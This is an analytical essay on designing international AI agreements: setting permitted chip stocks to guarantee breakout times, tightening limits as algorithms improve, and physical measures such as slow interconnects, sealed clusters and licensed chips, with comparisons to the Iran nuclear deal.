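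Some Chinese specialists also fear what American models can already do. After the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

The breakout times give China at least as much reason to worry as they give the United States. In the earlier example, governments with a settled procedure needed two and a half months to decide and act after detecting a violation. An American breakout with the whole national stock would take 2.6 months, which would leave China almost no margin. A Chinese one would take 3.5 to 4.6 months, so the United States would have at least a month to spare.

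Lohn also warns against assuming that China wants the same thing as the United States. In his account, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China is trying to spread cheap models that are good enough. If that is right, Beijing might accept limits on very large training runs more readily than limits on the chips that run models for its customers.

### The countries that make the chips

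Many of the companies that the United States and China would need to expand their chip stocks are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The governments of those countries could do little about an American breakout under a cap that left existing chips in place, because the United States would finish before any new chips arrived. They would have significant influence after deep cuts to chip stocks, when a violator with few chips would depend on foreign factories and toolmakers for more.

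That influence would favor the United States, because most of these countries are American allies or depend on American protection. Beijing could reasonably regard their factories as reserve capacity for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply. An agreement that limited chips in the two countries but didn't cover these factories would be much more attractive to Washington than to Beijing.

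Plan A would put the factories under joint American and Chinese control. Scott Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten treats this as easy, because the companies are all in the two countries or in "client states kept on very short leashes". Other countries would join later as observers with little say. This probably underestimates their bargaining power. Taiwan would have to admit Chinese inspectors to the factories that give other countries a reason to defend it, and it could demand security guarantees in return. The Dutch and South Korean governments would also give up sales worth many billions, and could ask for a share of the permitted compute.

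## Setting permitted chip stocks to guarantee a minimum breakout time

Negotiators would choose a minimum breakout time, long enough to cover the response time and a margin for error, and then calculate how many chips each party could keep. This reverses the earlier estimates, which started from a stock of chips and calculated how soon it could train a forbidden model.

### Solving for the number of chips

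Rearranging the training-time formula gives:

permitted chips = training compute of the forbidden model ÷ (minimum breakout time × useful speed per chip)

At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, one H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. To keep a run of 10^26 FLOP a year away, the limit is:

10^26 ÷ (1.26 × 10^22) ≈ 7,900 H100s

That limit holds only for today's methods. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year, the limit for the same capability falls to about 2,600 after one year and 900 after two. The table repeats the calculation for larger models, and its last column compares the starting limit with the world stock at the end of 2025. That stock was about 22 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled chips made up 3% of it.

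| Forbidden model (FLOP) | Limit now | After one year | After two years | Limit now as share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 2,600 | 900 | 0.04% |
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 26,000 | 8,800 | 0.4% |
| 10^28 | 790,000 | 260,000 | 88,000 | 4% |
| 10^29 | 7.9 million | 2.6 million | 880,000 | 36% |

A limit of 7,900 H100-equivalents would end most commercial AI. OpenAI alone used about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, roughly half of them to serve customers. The limit would also come too late, since several developers have already trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP.

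An endpoint of 10^29 FLOP, a hundred times the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, is much less restrictive. The United States would give up nearly three-quarters of its estimated 29 million chips, and China, with about 4 million, would give up none. After two years of threefold annual progress, each country would be limited to 880,000 chips.

A limit on the stock alone therefore works only if training a dangerous model takes far more compute than training today's models, or if governments accept a drastic cut in civilian use. Most designers don't want to rely on either condition, so they let parties keep more chips and restrict how the chips are used. Rules on use help inspectors notice a violation, but without physical obstacles they do little to slow a party that has openly left the agreement. Such a party could take a million chips that had been used for years to answer customers' questions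 and perform 10^26 FLOP with them in three days.

### Corrections to the simple sum

Hidden chips count towards a violator's total, so negotiators should subtract them from the permitted number. MIRI guesses that there could be 10,000 to 500,000 hidden chips, and even the low end exceeds the 7,900 that could do a 10^26 run in a year. The hidden chips alone could then finish the run in under a year, whatever the declared limit. For a 10^29 run, subtracting even 500,000 hidden chips leaves 7.4 million permitted chips.

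Factories matter more for the distant endpoint. A run of 10^29 FLOP takes about 95 million chip-months. Suppose a violator seizes factories that can deliver 2 million H100-equivalents a month, roughly Nvidia's rate in 2026, and the first chips arrive after five months. Over the remaining seven months, the new chips contribute about 49 million chip-months, more than half the total. The permitted stock would therefore have to fall from 7.9 million chips to about 3.8 million. If the violator could make only 100,000 a month, the permitted stock would have to fall by about 200,000 chips.

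The calculation also assumes that each party acts alone. If ten countries each held 7,900 chips and pooled them, they could finish the 10^26 run in 37 days. An agreement that gave every member the same allowance would need a further limit for allies that might leave it together.

Allowing for the time a violator spends on experiments raises the permitted stock. In the earlier comparison of the United States and China, a 12-month breakout time for an Astra-scale model allowed the United States 435,000 chips, because that calculation included trial runs, testing and the time needed to connect the chips. The table above allows 79,000 for a model of the same size. The larger number is a better guess at what a typical violator could do, but the smaller one is closer to a guarantee, since a well-prepared violator might finish its experiments in small permitted runs before leaving the agreement.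 Even the smaller number assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. With 8-bit arithmetic at 50%, a limit of 7,900 chips would fall to 3,200.

Guaranteeing a longer breakout time requires a lower chip limit than simple division suggests. The September 2026 proposal to model an AI pause on the Iran agreement sets a three-year target. Dividing the one-year limit of 7,900 chips by three gives about 2,600. But if methods improve threefold a year and the violator can use the improvements, its best plan is to wait about 25 months and then train for 11 months with the better methods. To keep it from finishing in under three years, the limit has to be about 900 chips from the first day. A one-year rule would permit the same number two years later, because methods would have improved by then.

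### Testing MIRI's thresholds

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) draft agreement, Scher and colleagues set the ban on training at 10^24 FLOP, well below the leading models of the time, because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. They did not derive the agreement's training limits from a breakout time. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. A training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars.

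Scher and colleagues checked the limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites against training time, so it is closer to a breakout calculation. They assumed 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, and their draft counts 8-bit operations in full. The table compares their assumptions with the slower speed used above. The times for the limit on further training of old models are based on the same speeds.

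| Threshold | FLOP | 16 H100s at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each | 16 H100s on the draft's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| Ban on further training of old models | 10^23 | 6 months | 73 days |
| Ban on new training runs | 10^24 | 5 years | 2 years |

The cluster limit works well as a safeguard for the ban on new training runs. A two-year run would take longer than any response time considered so far, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks it might be detected, though it doubts that inspectors could reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. Someone who owned 60 such clusters could link them and reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are.

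The limit on old models looks weaker. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them open to anyone, and the draft lets people keep using them and train them a little further. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours, which is 2 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP at the 5 to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for such training. One of the largest published gains from post-training would therefore have been below the threshold for the ban. It would have been above the threshold for monitoring, so inspectors could have refused it, but someone with 16 undeclared chips could have done it in about nine months without telling them.

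The draft sets no maximum number of declared chips. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, may limit annual chip production to replacing old chips and "modest expansion", with the stated aim of preventing a rapid breakout. The tens of millions of existing chips would remain. A party with a million of them would cross the 10^24 ban threshold in 42 minutes and could match Astra's training run in a month. The draft thus gives years of protection against a small hidden cluster, but its rules on chip numbers give almost none against a large state that openly withdraws.

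Even the protection against small clusters would weaken over time. According to Scher and colleagues, if algorithms improve threefold each year, the monitoring threshold must fall by two-thirds each year to keep up. It would drop from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years, and after three years a single H100 would exceed it. They expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that monitoring those computers would be practical and consider it morally undesirable. This is their main argument for banning research on better algorithms as well as large runs.

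Some of the erosion would happen before the agreement began. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines the agreement taking effect one or two years after the proposal. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the methods available at the time of the proposal. At the tenfold rate that Ho considers most likely, it would match a run of 10^26 FLOP after two years. The institute describes its thresholds as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP would still be too little for superintelligence, and that 10^22 would be too little even with illegally developed methods.

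### Trading chips for a better model

The calculations above assume that every violator starts training from scratch. A party that already has a good model has less work left, so its permitted chip stock must be smaller to guarantee the same breakout time. How much smaller depends on how strongly the number of chips affects the speed of the remaining work.

Halving the number of chips doubles the time needed for one training run with a known method, but it slows research by less. AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a tenfold cut in compute slows research sixfold, which implies that doubling the research time requires cutting compute by a factor of 2.4. Gan assumes an even weaker link, in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress.

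| Remaining work | Cut in chips that doubles breakout time | Cut that makes it ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 2× | 10× |
| Research, AI Futures Project's rule | 2.4× | 19× |
| Research, Gan's assumption | 4× | 100× |

In the earlier invented example, a violator needed 16 months starting from an older model and 6 months starting from a newer one, with the same chips. To keep the newer model and still have 16 months, parties would have to reduce their chips to 38% of the original number if time varied inversely with chips, 28% under AI Futures Project's rule, and 14% under Gan's assumption. The September 2026 proposal suggests that GPT-6 might require half the chips that Fable 5.0 would, which is a smaller cut than any of these, at least if the two models differ as much as those in the example.

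This trade is awkward for companies and their customers, because companies could run either an older model for many people or a newer one for a few. Inspectors can also count chips more easily than they can confirm that a model was deleted, because a copy fits on a portable drive. If negotiators allowed more chips in exchange for deleting the newer model, and one party secretly kept a copy, its breakout time would be 6 months instead of the 16 the agreement was designed to guarantee. It is safer to set the permitted chip stock based on the best model a violator might still have. Deleting a model would then add to the safety margin but would not entitle any party to more chips.

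### Limits that tighten as algorithms improve

A fixed limit on chips gives less protection every year as algorithms improve, so an agreement needs a way to lower the limit. Deciding by how much is difficult because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. After two years, a limit of 7,900 chips would have to fall to 3,100 at Gundlach's low estimate, 900 if progress is threefold a year, 79 at Ho's central estimate, and two at MIRI's estimate of 60-fold a year.

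With threefold annual progress, the permitted stock must shrink by 67% a year. Failures at the 13% rate assumed earlier would remove far fewer chips than that, so owners would have to give up working ones. Companies would be reluctant to invest in data centres that they might have to empty within two years, and governments might have to pay them for the chips.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the algorithmic progress that undermines them. The innovations in the catalogue needed such different amounts of compute that doubling or halving a cap would only slightly change how many it blocked. An agreement would need either to restrict research, as MIRI's draft does, or to cut the cap repeatedly.

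The starting limit depends on how often it is reviewed, because it must still be safe on the day before the next review, when methods have improved the most. If progress is threefold each year, negotiators should start at a third of the calculated number for annual reviews and a twenty-seventh for reviews every three years.

Scher and colleagues propose a general review conference every three years but would allow quicker changes to the technical limits. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower the training thresholds or the permitted cluster size at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it.

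That veto is a weakness, because the country most likely to oppose a cut is one that has found a better method and wants to keep its chips. Negotiators could instead have the limit fall each year by an agreed factor unless both countries voted to suspend the cut. A country that wanted to keep more chips would then have to persuade its rival that algorithms had stopped improving. That would be a better way to assign the burden of proof, though it would make the agreement harder to reach.

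To measure progress, the draft's technical body would test what a given amount of compute can produce, using models trained in the monitored range of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. It would also watch for new ways to get more out of old models, such as better prompts. These tests would catch improvements that spread openly but miss methods that a violator kept secret, because monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list. The measured rate of progress would therefore be a minimum, and a cautious agreement would reduce permitted chip stocks faster than the tests suggested.

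Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the opposite adjustment, raising a limit on training compute in steps as AI becomes safer to develop. The condition for each step should reflect the real risk, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it only on paper. Signatories must also be able to agree that the condition has been met, which conflicts with the first aim because progress in safety research is hard to measure. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed first period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for AI.

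Each such step would also change the permitted stock. A higher training limit produces better models, which leave a violator with less to do, so negotiators who want to keep the same breakout time have to lower the number of chips. A known date for the next step could also shorten breakout time. Finke warns that developers who expect restrictions to end may use the time beforehand to prepare. Breakout time would then be shortest just before the date, when they had their code and data ready.

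Finke also suggests that a state should give four months' notice before it withdraws, based on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far. The notice period is meant to let members react if an outsider starts building a site large enough to reach their limit. It should not be counted towards the guaranteed breakout time, because a state in a hurry to break the cap has no reason to withdraw lawfully and wait four months.

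### When the permitted stock keeps growing

Plan A in *AI 2040* does the reverse of tightening. It holds back algorithms and lets compute grow, so that capabilities rise slowly and people benefit from more AI in the meantime. The result is a compute overhang, a large stock of chips that the rules keep away from dangerous research and that a violator could turn to it at once. Davidson, in the critique published by Forethought, calls these chips "dry tinder" and gives the growth rates behind the scenario. From 2030 to 2033 compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which is fivefold. From 2034 to 2040 it grows by 0.1 to 0.3. Davidson applies the faster rate for one more year after the start of 2033 and the middle of the slower range after that:

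by 2033: 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100-fold

from 2033 to 2040: 0.7 + (6 × 0.2) = 1.9 orders of magnitude, or roughly another 100-fold

Compute in 2040 is then about 10,000 times what it was in 2030. AI Futures Project estimates a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute, so the two tenfold increases by 2033 would make an intelligence explosion 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. The four by 2040 would make it 5^4 = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

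The answer depends heavily on the factor of five, because the calculation raises it to the fourth power. The group's 80% interval for the effect of a tenfold cut was 3.5 to 8. The table applies those values in reverse.

| Speed-up per tenfold compute | By 2033 | By 2040 | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 12× | 150× | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5× | 25× | 625× | 15 days | 14 hours |
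| 8× | 64× | 4,100× | 6 days | 2 hours |

Growth in compute matters as much. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A's permits as allowing one doubling a year, which is close to the top of the scenario's later range but far below its early rate. If compute doubled every year, it would grow eightfold by 2033 and about a thousandfold by 2040. The explosion would then take 12 weeks in 2033 (4 times faster) and 3 days in 2040 (130 times faster).

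The figures for the latest years are not very reliable, because the rule is a judgement about a tenfold change and the 2040 figure applies it to a ten-thousandfold one. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many chips are available, and a training run spread over more chips loses time to communication between them. But the conclusion holds even if the error is large, because an explosion lasting 12 weeks would still end before a government that needs six months to decide had acted.

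Gan reaches a similar result using the game described earlier, in which two countries keep a pause only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than they gain from the pause. With the paper's illustrative values, the pause holds only if the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. This condition fails after 18.9 months if compute doubles every six months, and after 10.9 months if it doubles every three. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the 18.9 months to 31.8, but the condition still eventually fails if compute keeps growing.

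Compute in *AI 2040* doubles about every five months until 2034, close to Gan's main assumption. After that it doubles only every one to three years, so the margin during the scenario's planned five-year pause from 2035 would shrink more slowly than in Gan's model. In that model, the leader's time to respond shrinks only because the follower's research capacity grows while both countries wait. If the chip stock were frozen and nobody secretly improved their methods, a breakout begun in the third year of a pause would take as long as one begun on the first day.

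Growth also increases the number of possible violators. According to Forethought's critique, more companies and countries would gain enough chips for a rapid intelligence explosion during the 2030s. Under Plan A, they could also study algorithms that companies had published but no one was allowed to use, and a violator could adopt them all at once. A government that believed a rival could reach superintelligence within a week would be tempted to act first.

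How bad this is depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson gives two extremes. If an uncontrolled explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction were 10%, the extra chips could create the danger the plan was meant to avoid. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that AI Futures Project's main safeguard is a threat to destroy a violator's compute.

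### Growing through chips or through methods

Davidson would rather start with the opposite policy, banning new data centres and chip factories while AI improves slowly through better software.

Software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and the training-time formula shows how much this matters. In one example, an open violator has 7.9 million chips, a secret project has 500,000, and a model needs 10^29 FLOP to train with current methods.

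| Change | Open violator | Secret project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 16 years |
| Ten times as many permitted chips | 5 weeks | 16 years |
| Methods that need a tenth of the compute | 5 weeks | 19 months |

Growth through more chips and growth through better methods are equally dangerous when the violator acts openly. Only better methods bring a dangerous system within reach of a secret project, provided that the project can obtain them and that they work on its smaller stock of chips. Growth through chips is therefore safer if we consider only a single training run. Davidson's argument against it concerns what happens after that run, when a violator with many more chips could run many more experiments and improve its models much faster.

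In its critique, Forethought acknowledges that leaks are a problem and suggests three ways to reduce it. Developers could protect their code better, prefer methods that help only at very large scale, and tailor their software so closely to their own chips that it would run badly on others. The last two would limit what a thief gained, but they would also give a party that openly broke the caps methods well suited to its large declared chip stock.

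Safety is another reason to prefer chips. Developers can make a large model more capable while it still writes out its reasoning in words that people can check. Getting the same capability from a smaller model may require "neuralese", reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot read. Davidson agrees that growth through compute is probably safer in this respect, but thinks developers will eventually have to learn to control systems that reason in neuralese.

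Davidson still leans towards starting with software, because that choice is easier to change. If inspectors later prove they can detect violations quickly, governments can permit more chips. If governments start with chips and detection fails, they have to dismantle very expensive data centres and factories, against the wishes of everyone who depends on them.

This argument holds for hardware, since governments can buy back chips or cut off their power, but not for software, since they cannot withdraw a published method. Each published method permanently lowers the number of chips that is safe to permit. Starting with software therefore keeps open the option of adding chips later but reduces how many can be added safely.

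Which mistake is worse depends on which violator negotiators fear most. If inspectors can find nearly all hidden chips, leaked methods matter less, and a frozen stock is the better protection against an open breakout. If several hundred thousand chips might remain hidden, a single tenfold improvement in methods could shorten a secret project by more than a decade (see the table). Davidson is not sure which approach is safer, and suspects that AI Futures Project isn't sure either.

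## Physical measures that slow the return to large-scale training

Physical measures would force a party that openly leaves an agreement to reconnect, reinstall or rebuild something before it could train a large model. Countries could then keep more chips than they could under a simple cap on chip stocks, provided the extra work takes long enough to matter.

### Why training needs faster links than everyday use

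In a large training run, many copies of a model each learn from different text. At each step, every copy produces a list of proposed changes to the model's weights, and the copies usually exchange and average these lists before the next step. Each list has an entry for every weight. A group of chips that answers users' questions only receives prompts and sends back replies, so it has little need to communicate with other groups.

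Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Meta did most of the first-stage training in groups of 128 chips, called pods. At two bytes per weight and 6.2 seconds per step, each pod had to send:

405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

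A pod used to answer questions needs about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less than a pod of the same size used for training. A treaty could therefore limit the links between pods to a speed that is enough for answering questions but far too slow for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest 125 kilobytes per second as an illustration. They assumed that better methods might cut training traffic 10,000-fold. Even then, a training run at that limit would take about 100 times as long, so a 29-day run would last about eight years.

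### Limiting links and cluster size

The owner would install network equipment with a slow setting for answering questions and a fast one for loading models. Loading Llama at the slow setting would take about 75 days. Inspectors could check the setting by camera without seeing any code or weights. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists connections between devices among the features of compute that inspectors can measure.

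In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on four chips in two machines. Training sent about a gigabyte per second between the machines, while answering questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second, not far below their limit of one megabyte per second. Their monitor also flagged a training method that communicates less often. But the prototype was only software on the owner's machines, so the owner could falsify its reports. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that secure hardware for monitoring network traffic still needs demonstrations and pilots.

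Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a more ambitious design that treats a rack of 72 chips as one pod. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long, which would stretch a three-month run to almost 90 years. The protection is weaker for models no larger than today's, which matters if the forbidden model is on the scale of GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has built the design yet. It would also be less convenient for developers, because web searches and other tools would have to run outside the pods, and researchers could not fine-tune models inside them.

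These large penalties apply only while the limits are in place, so they mainly deter a party that trains secretly on declared chips. In an open breakout, the party would change the equipment. Scher and Thiergart concede that this would be very easy, and compare it to the American withdrawal from the Iran agreement. The limits would then lengthen breakout time by however long it takes to refit the links, perhaps one to eight weeks, though nobody has timed it.

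*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to cap cluster size: a fixed pod whose chips communicate quickly only with each other, or an adjustable limit on how many chips can connect. Manufacturers could build a fixed pod into new chips, and a violator might need months to replace those chips, but this would not affect the tens of millions of chips already in use. An adjustable limit suits existing chips better but is easier to undo.

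Both kinds of limit leave a serious gap for reinforcement learning. Most of this training consists of generating answers, which needs little traffic between pods. A single 128-chip pod could repeat DeepSeek's R1-Zero training in about 33 days if the model fitted into its memory. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning and warn that link limits may not stop it. A party that already has a strong pretrained model could therefore make considerable progress with every link limit still in place. Smaller pods would slow reinforcement learning down, but they would also make large models less efficient to run.

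### Spreading chips over distant sites

Spreading chips across distant sites has a similar purpose but is less reliable. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, and Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from a calculation for ten gigawatts of chips at many sites. If fast cables already join the sites, a violator doesn't need to make any physical changes. Otherwise, it must lay cables or move the chips, which could take months. Inspectors would notice lorries at the sites more easily than a change in how existing cables are used. Ordinary customers would lose little, since AI models can answer questions well from many small sites, but companies would pay for more buildings and staff.

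### Sealed chips and stored parts

A stricter measure is to switch the chips off. The owner cuts the power to the racks, and inspectors seal the doors and put cameras in the hall. Seals and cameras are old, cheap technology, and a broken seal would be visible almost at once. However, nobody can use the chips while they are off. Restoring power might take days, and testing the machines a few weeks.

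Inspectors could also remove essential parts, such as network switches, cables or power supplies, and store them elsewhere. If the parts stay in the same country, this adds little more than the time needed to deliver them back. If a rival holds them, the violator has to find replacements, which could take anywhere from two weeks to a year, depending on what it had in stock. The agreement would therefore need to count spare switches as carefully as chips.

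Iran's centrifuges show how storage can work in practice. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran stored its excess machines under continuous monitoring, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* reports that Iran removed 4,112 machines from one hall at Natanz, at about 147 a day, and put them in another hall at the same site.

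The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that it could restore its old enrichment capacity in 45 days, according to the Belfer Center's *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*. He had a motive to exaggerate, but the claim was not absurd, because Iran had been running some 9,000 centrifuges before the deal and needed to reinstall only about 4,000 of them, or 90 a day.

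In *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, Misztal and Ruhe (2022) assumed that Iran would need only three weeks to reinstall some 3,000 stored centrifuges under a revived agreement, including about 1,850 advanced ones. Those three weeks were little more than a tenth of their 26-week breakout estimate. They wanted Iran to destroy the advanced centrifuges or ship them out. JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges* reports that the institute of the former inspector David Albright also warned that storing these centrifuges would not preserve a 12-month breakout time.

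Iran's actual pace was much slower. On 2 December 2020 it told inspectors that it would install three more groups of IR-2m machines, an advanced type, alongside the one already running (IAEA, 2020). It later extended the plan. By 7 March three groups of 174 machines were enriching uranium and a fourth was in place (IAEA, 2021). By 21 April there were six (Murphy, 2021). That is about 870 extra machines in 20 weeks, or six a day. At this rate, the 1,850 advanced machines would have taken ten months. But Iran was increasing pressure on other governments in stages rather than racing for a bomb, and some of the machines may have been new, so the figure does not rule out a much faster reinstallation.

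Iran could also end monitoring easily. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records that Iran gave eight days' notice before it stopped the agreement's extra inspections, although a temporary arrangement preserved some of them. A government could end the monitoring of sealed AI chips just as easily, but ordering inspectors to leave would itself warn other countries.

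Iran removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*. Five years later, Iran was exceeding the nuclear deal's enrichment limits, but the IAEA found that it had not resumed building the reactor to its original design. The concrete was not necessarily the reason, because Iran may have wanted the reactor less than the centrifuges.

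### Chips that need renewed permission

Manufacturers could also make chips that stop working unless an outside authority regularly renews their digital licences. A secure processor next to each chip would check that its licence was valid and shut the chip down when the licence expired. If both the United States and China had to approve each renewal, either could stop the other's chips by refusing.

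The licence period has to be much shorter than a training run. With a 30-day licence, a million H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, before a refusal to renew had any effect. A weekly licence would stop the run about a quarter of the way through at most. Once the chips stop, the delay depends on how long a state needs to replace them or get them working again, which nobody has measured.

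Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Such devices are not yet ready for use against a determined state. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology for Plan A is one to two years away. Civilian users would notice little in normal times, but a political dispute could lead to the shutdown of AI services at hospitals and companies as well as the research clusters.

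### Hosting chips abroad

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggests putting new data centres in third countries, such as American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). The main purpose is to let a rival destroy them without attacking the owner's territory, but it also gives the host government control of the power supply.

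The owner of chips hosted abroad could use them remotely until the host cut off access, so hosting adds no delay if the host does nothing. Moving the chips home would take at least three months if an empty data centre was waiting, judging by the installation at Abilene, and well over a year without one. Large shipments would be hard to miss. Hosting would also require customers to accept foreign control over services they relied on.

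In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats host countries as convenient locations, although they have their own interests. A host that depends on the owner for trade or protection might hesitate for weeks, long enough for a short training run. The plan also leaves older chips in the owner's country, so it could keep breakout time from shrinking as the stock grows but would not lengthen it for a country that already has millions of chips.

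### Dismantling chips and factories

Destroying chips is technically simple, and inspectors can watch it happen. A violator would then depend on new production, which takes five months if factories are running and a decade or more if it must reinvent the chipmaking machines. Destruction therefore offers the longest delays, but civilian users lose the chips permanently. Closing factories would also affect phones, cars and other products, unless the agreement spared the production lines that serve them.

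The table compares the measures for a party that openly leaves the agreement. Times marked with an asterisk are judgements that have not been tested directly.

| Measure | Time to reverse | Would others see it? | Civilian cost | Available in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links between racks | 1–8 weeks* | Yes, with cameras | Low for chatbots, high for research | Small prototype |
| Cluster cap, adjustable | 1–8 weeks* | Yes, with cameras | Moderate | Partly |
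| Cluster cap, built into chips | 5 months or more* | Probably | Moderate | Proposal |
| Distant sites | None to 6 months* | Only if chips move | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Power off, under seal | Days to 8 weeks* | Yes, almost at once | Total while sealed | Yes |
| Key parts stored elsewhere | 2 weeks to 1 year* | Yes, if inspectors hold them | High | Yes |
| Renewed permission | Unknown after the licence expires | Partly | Low until a dispute | Not secure enough |
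| Hosting abroad | None to 16 months or more* | Yes, if chips move | Moderate | Yes |
| Dismantling | 5 months to over 10 years* | Yes | Permanent | Yes |

### A sealed cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose 100,000 H100-equivalents are sealed in their racks, with the power off and the links between racks stored nearby. Galileo Research (2026) reports that the first 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis took 122 days to build. Restarting a cluster that is already built should not take longer than that, so the slow column below totals 122 days. The division into steps and the figures in the other two columns are invented.

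| Step | Fast (days) | Middle (days) | Slow (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing seals, restoring power and cooling | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Reconnecting the racks | 7 | 21 | 56 |
| Testing and replacing failed parts | 4 | 14 | 28 |
| Restarting the training software | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| Total restart time | 14 | 49 | 122 |
| With a 29-day run of 10^26 FLOP | 43 | 78 | 151 |
| With a 290-day run of 10^27 FLOP | 304 | 339 | 412 |

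In the middle case, the seals make the shorter project 2.7 times as long but add only 17% to the longer one. Governments with a settled procedure needed about 76 days to decide and act in the earlier example. If a broken seal alerted them on the first day, they would act two days before the shorter project finished. Without the seals, they would be more than six weeks late. Governments that needed eight months would be too late for the shorter project in every column, but in time for the longer one even without seals.

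Destroying half the chips would be a better defence against the longer run, which would then take 580 days. The other 50,000 chips would still be available to the public. But it would add only 29 days to the shorter run, less than the seals add in the middle case.

Combining measures delays a violator by less than the sum of their separate delays, because the violator can work on several at once. One team could reconnect the racks while another brought chips home from abroad and a third ran experiments on whatever hardware was already working. Negotiators should count the longest delay and add others only where one job has to wait for another.

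## Staying within the rules while keeping the option to leave

Seals and slow links delay a party that leaves an agreement, but the party can shorten the delay beforehand without breaking any rule. For example, it could train crews to reconnect racks or keep spare switches in the next building. This is hedging, which means complying with an agreement while keeping the means to leave it quickly. If a party cheats by using undeclared chips or training a forbidden model, inspectors who find the evidence can prove a violation, but if it only hedges, they can watch it for years and find no violation.

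Hedging can shorten breakout time a great deal. Under the earlier limit of 435,000 chips, an American project to match GPT-6 Astra would take 12 months. Experiments and trial runs account for 77% of that project's chip time. If small permitted runs could cover all of them in advance, the main run would take 2.2 months. Connecting the chips, post-training and testing would add 2.5 months, for a total of 4.7. Keeping the chips connected would save another month, leaving 3.7. Some experiments need large runs, so 3.7 months is the best case for the hedger. In that case, governments that need 6.5 months to respond would be too late, even though the number of chips has not changed.

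### Nuclear hedging and the case of Japan

Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official, gave "nuclear hedging" its usual meaning in *Never Say Never Again* (2002/03). A state hedges if it maintains, or appears to maintain, a realistic option to build nuclear weapons with its own technology within a few weeks to a few years.

Vipin Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2016/17) treats hedging as one of four ways to pursue a bomb. The others are sprinting (similar to an open breakout), hiding (similar to a sneakout), and working under the protection of a major power. Some hedgers acquire the technology with no clear plan for a weapon, some want insurance in case an ally abandons them, and some lack only a political decision to build a weapon.

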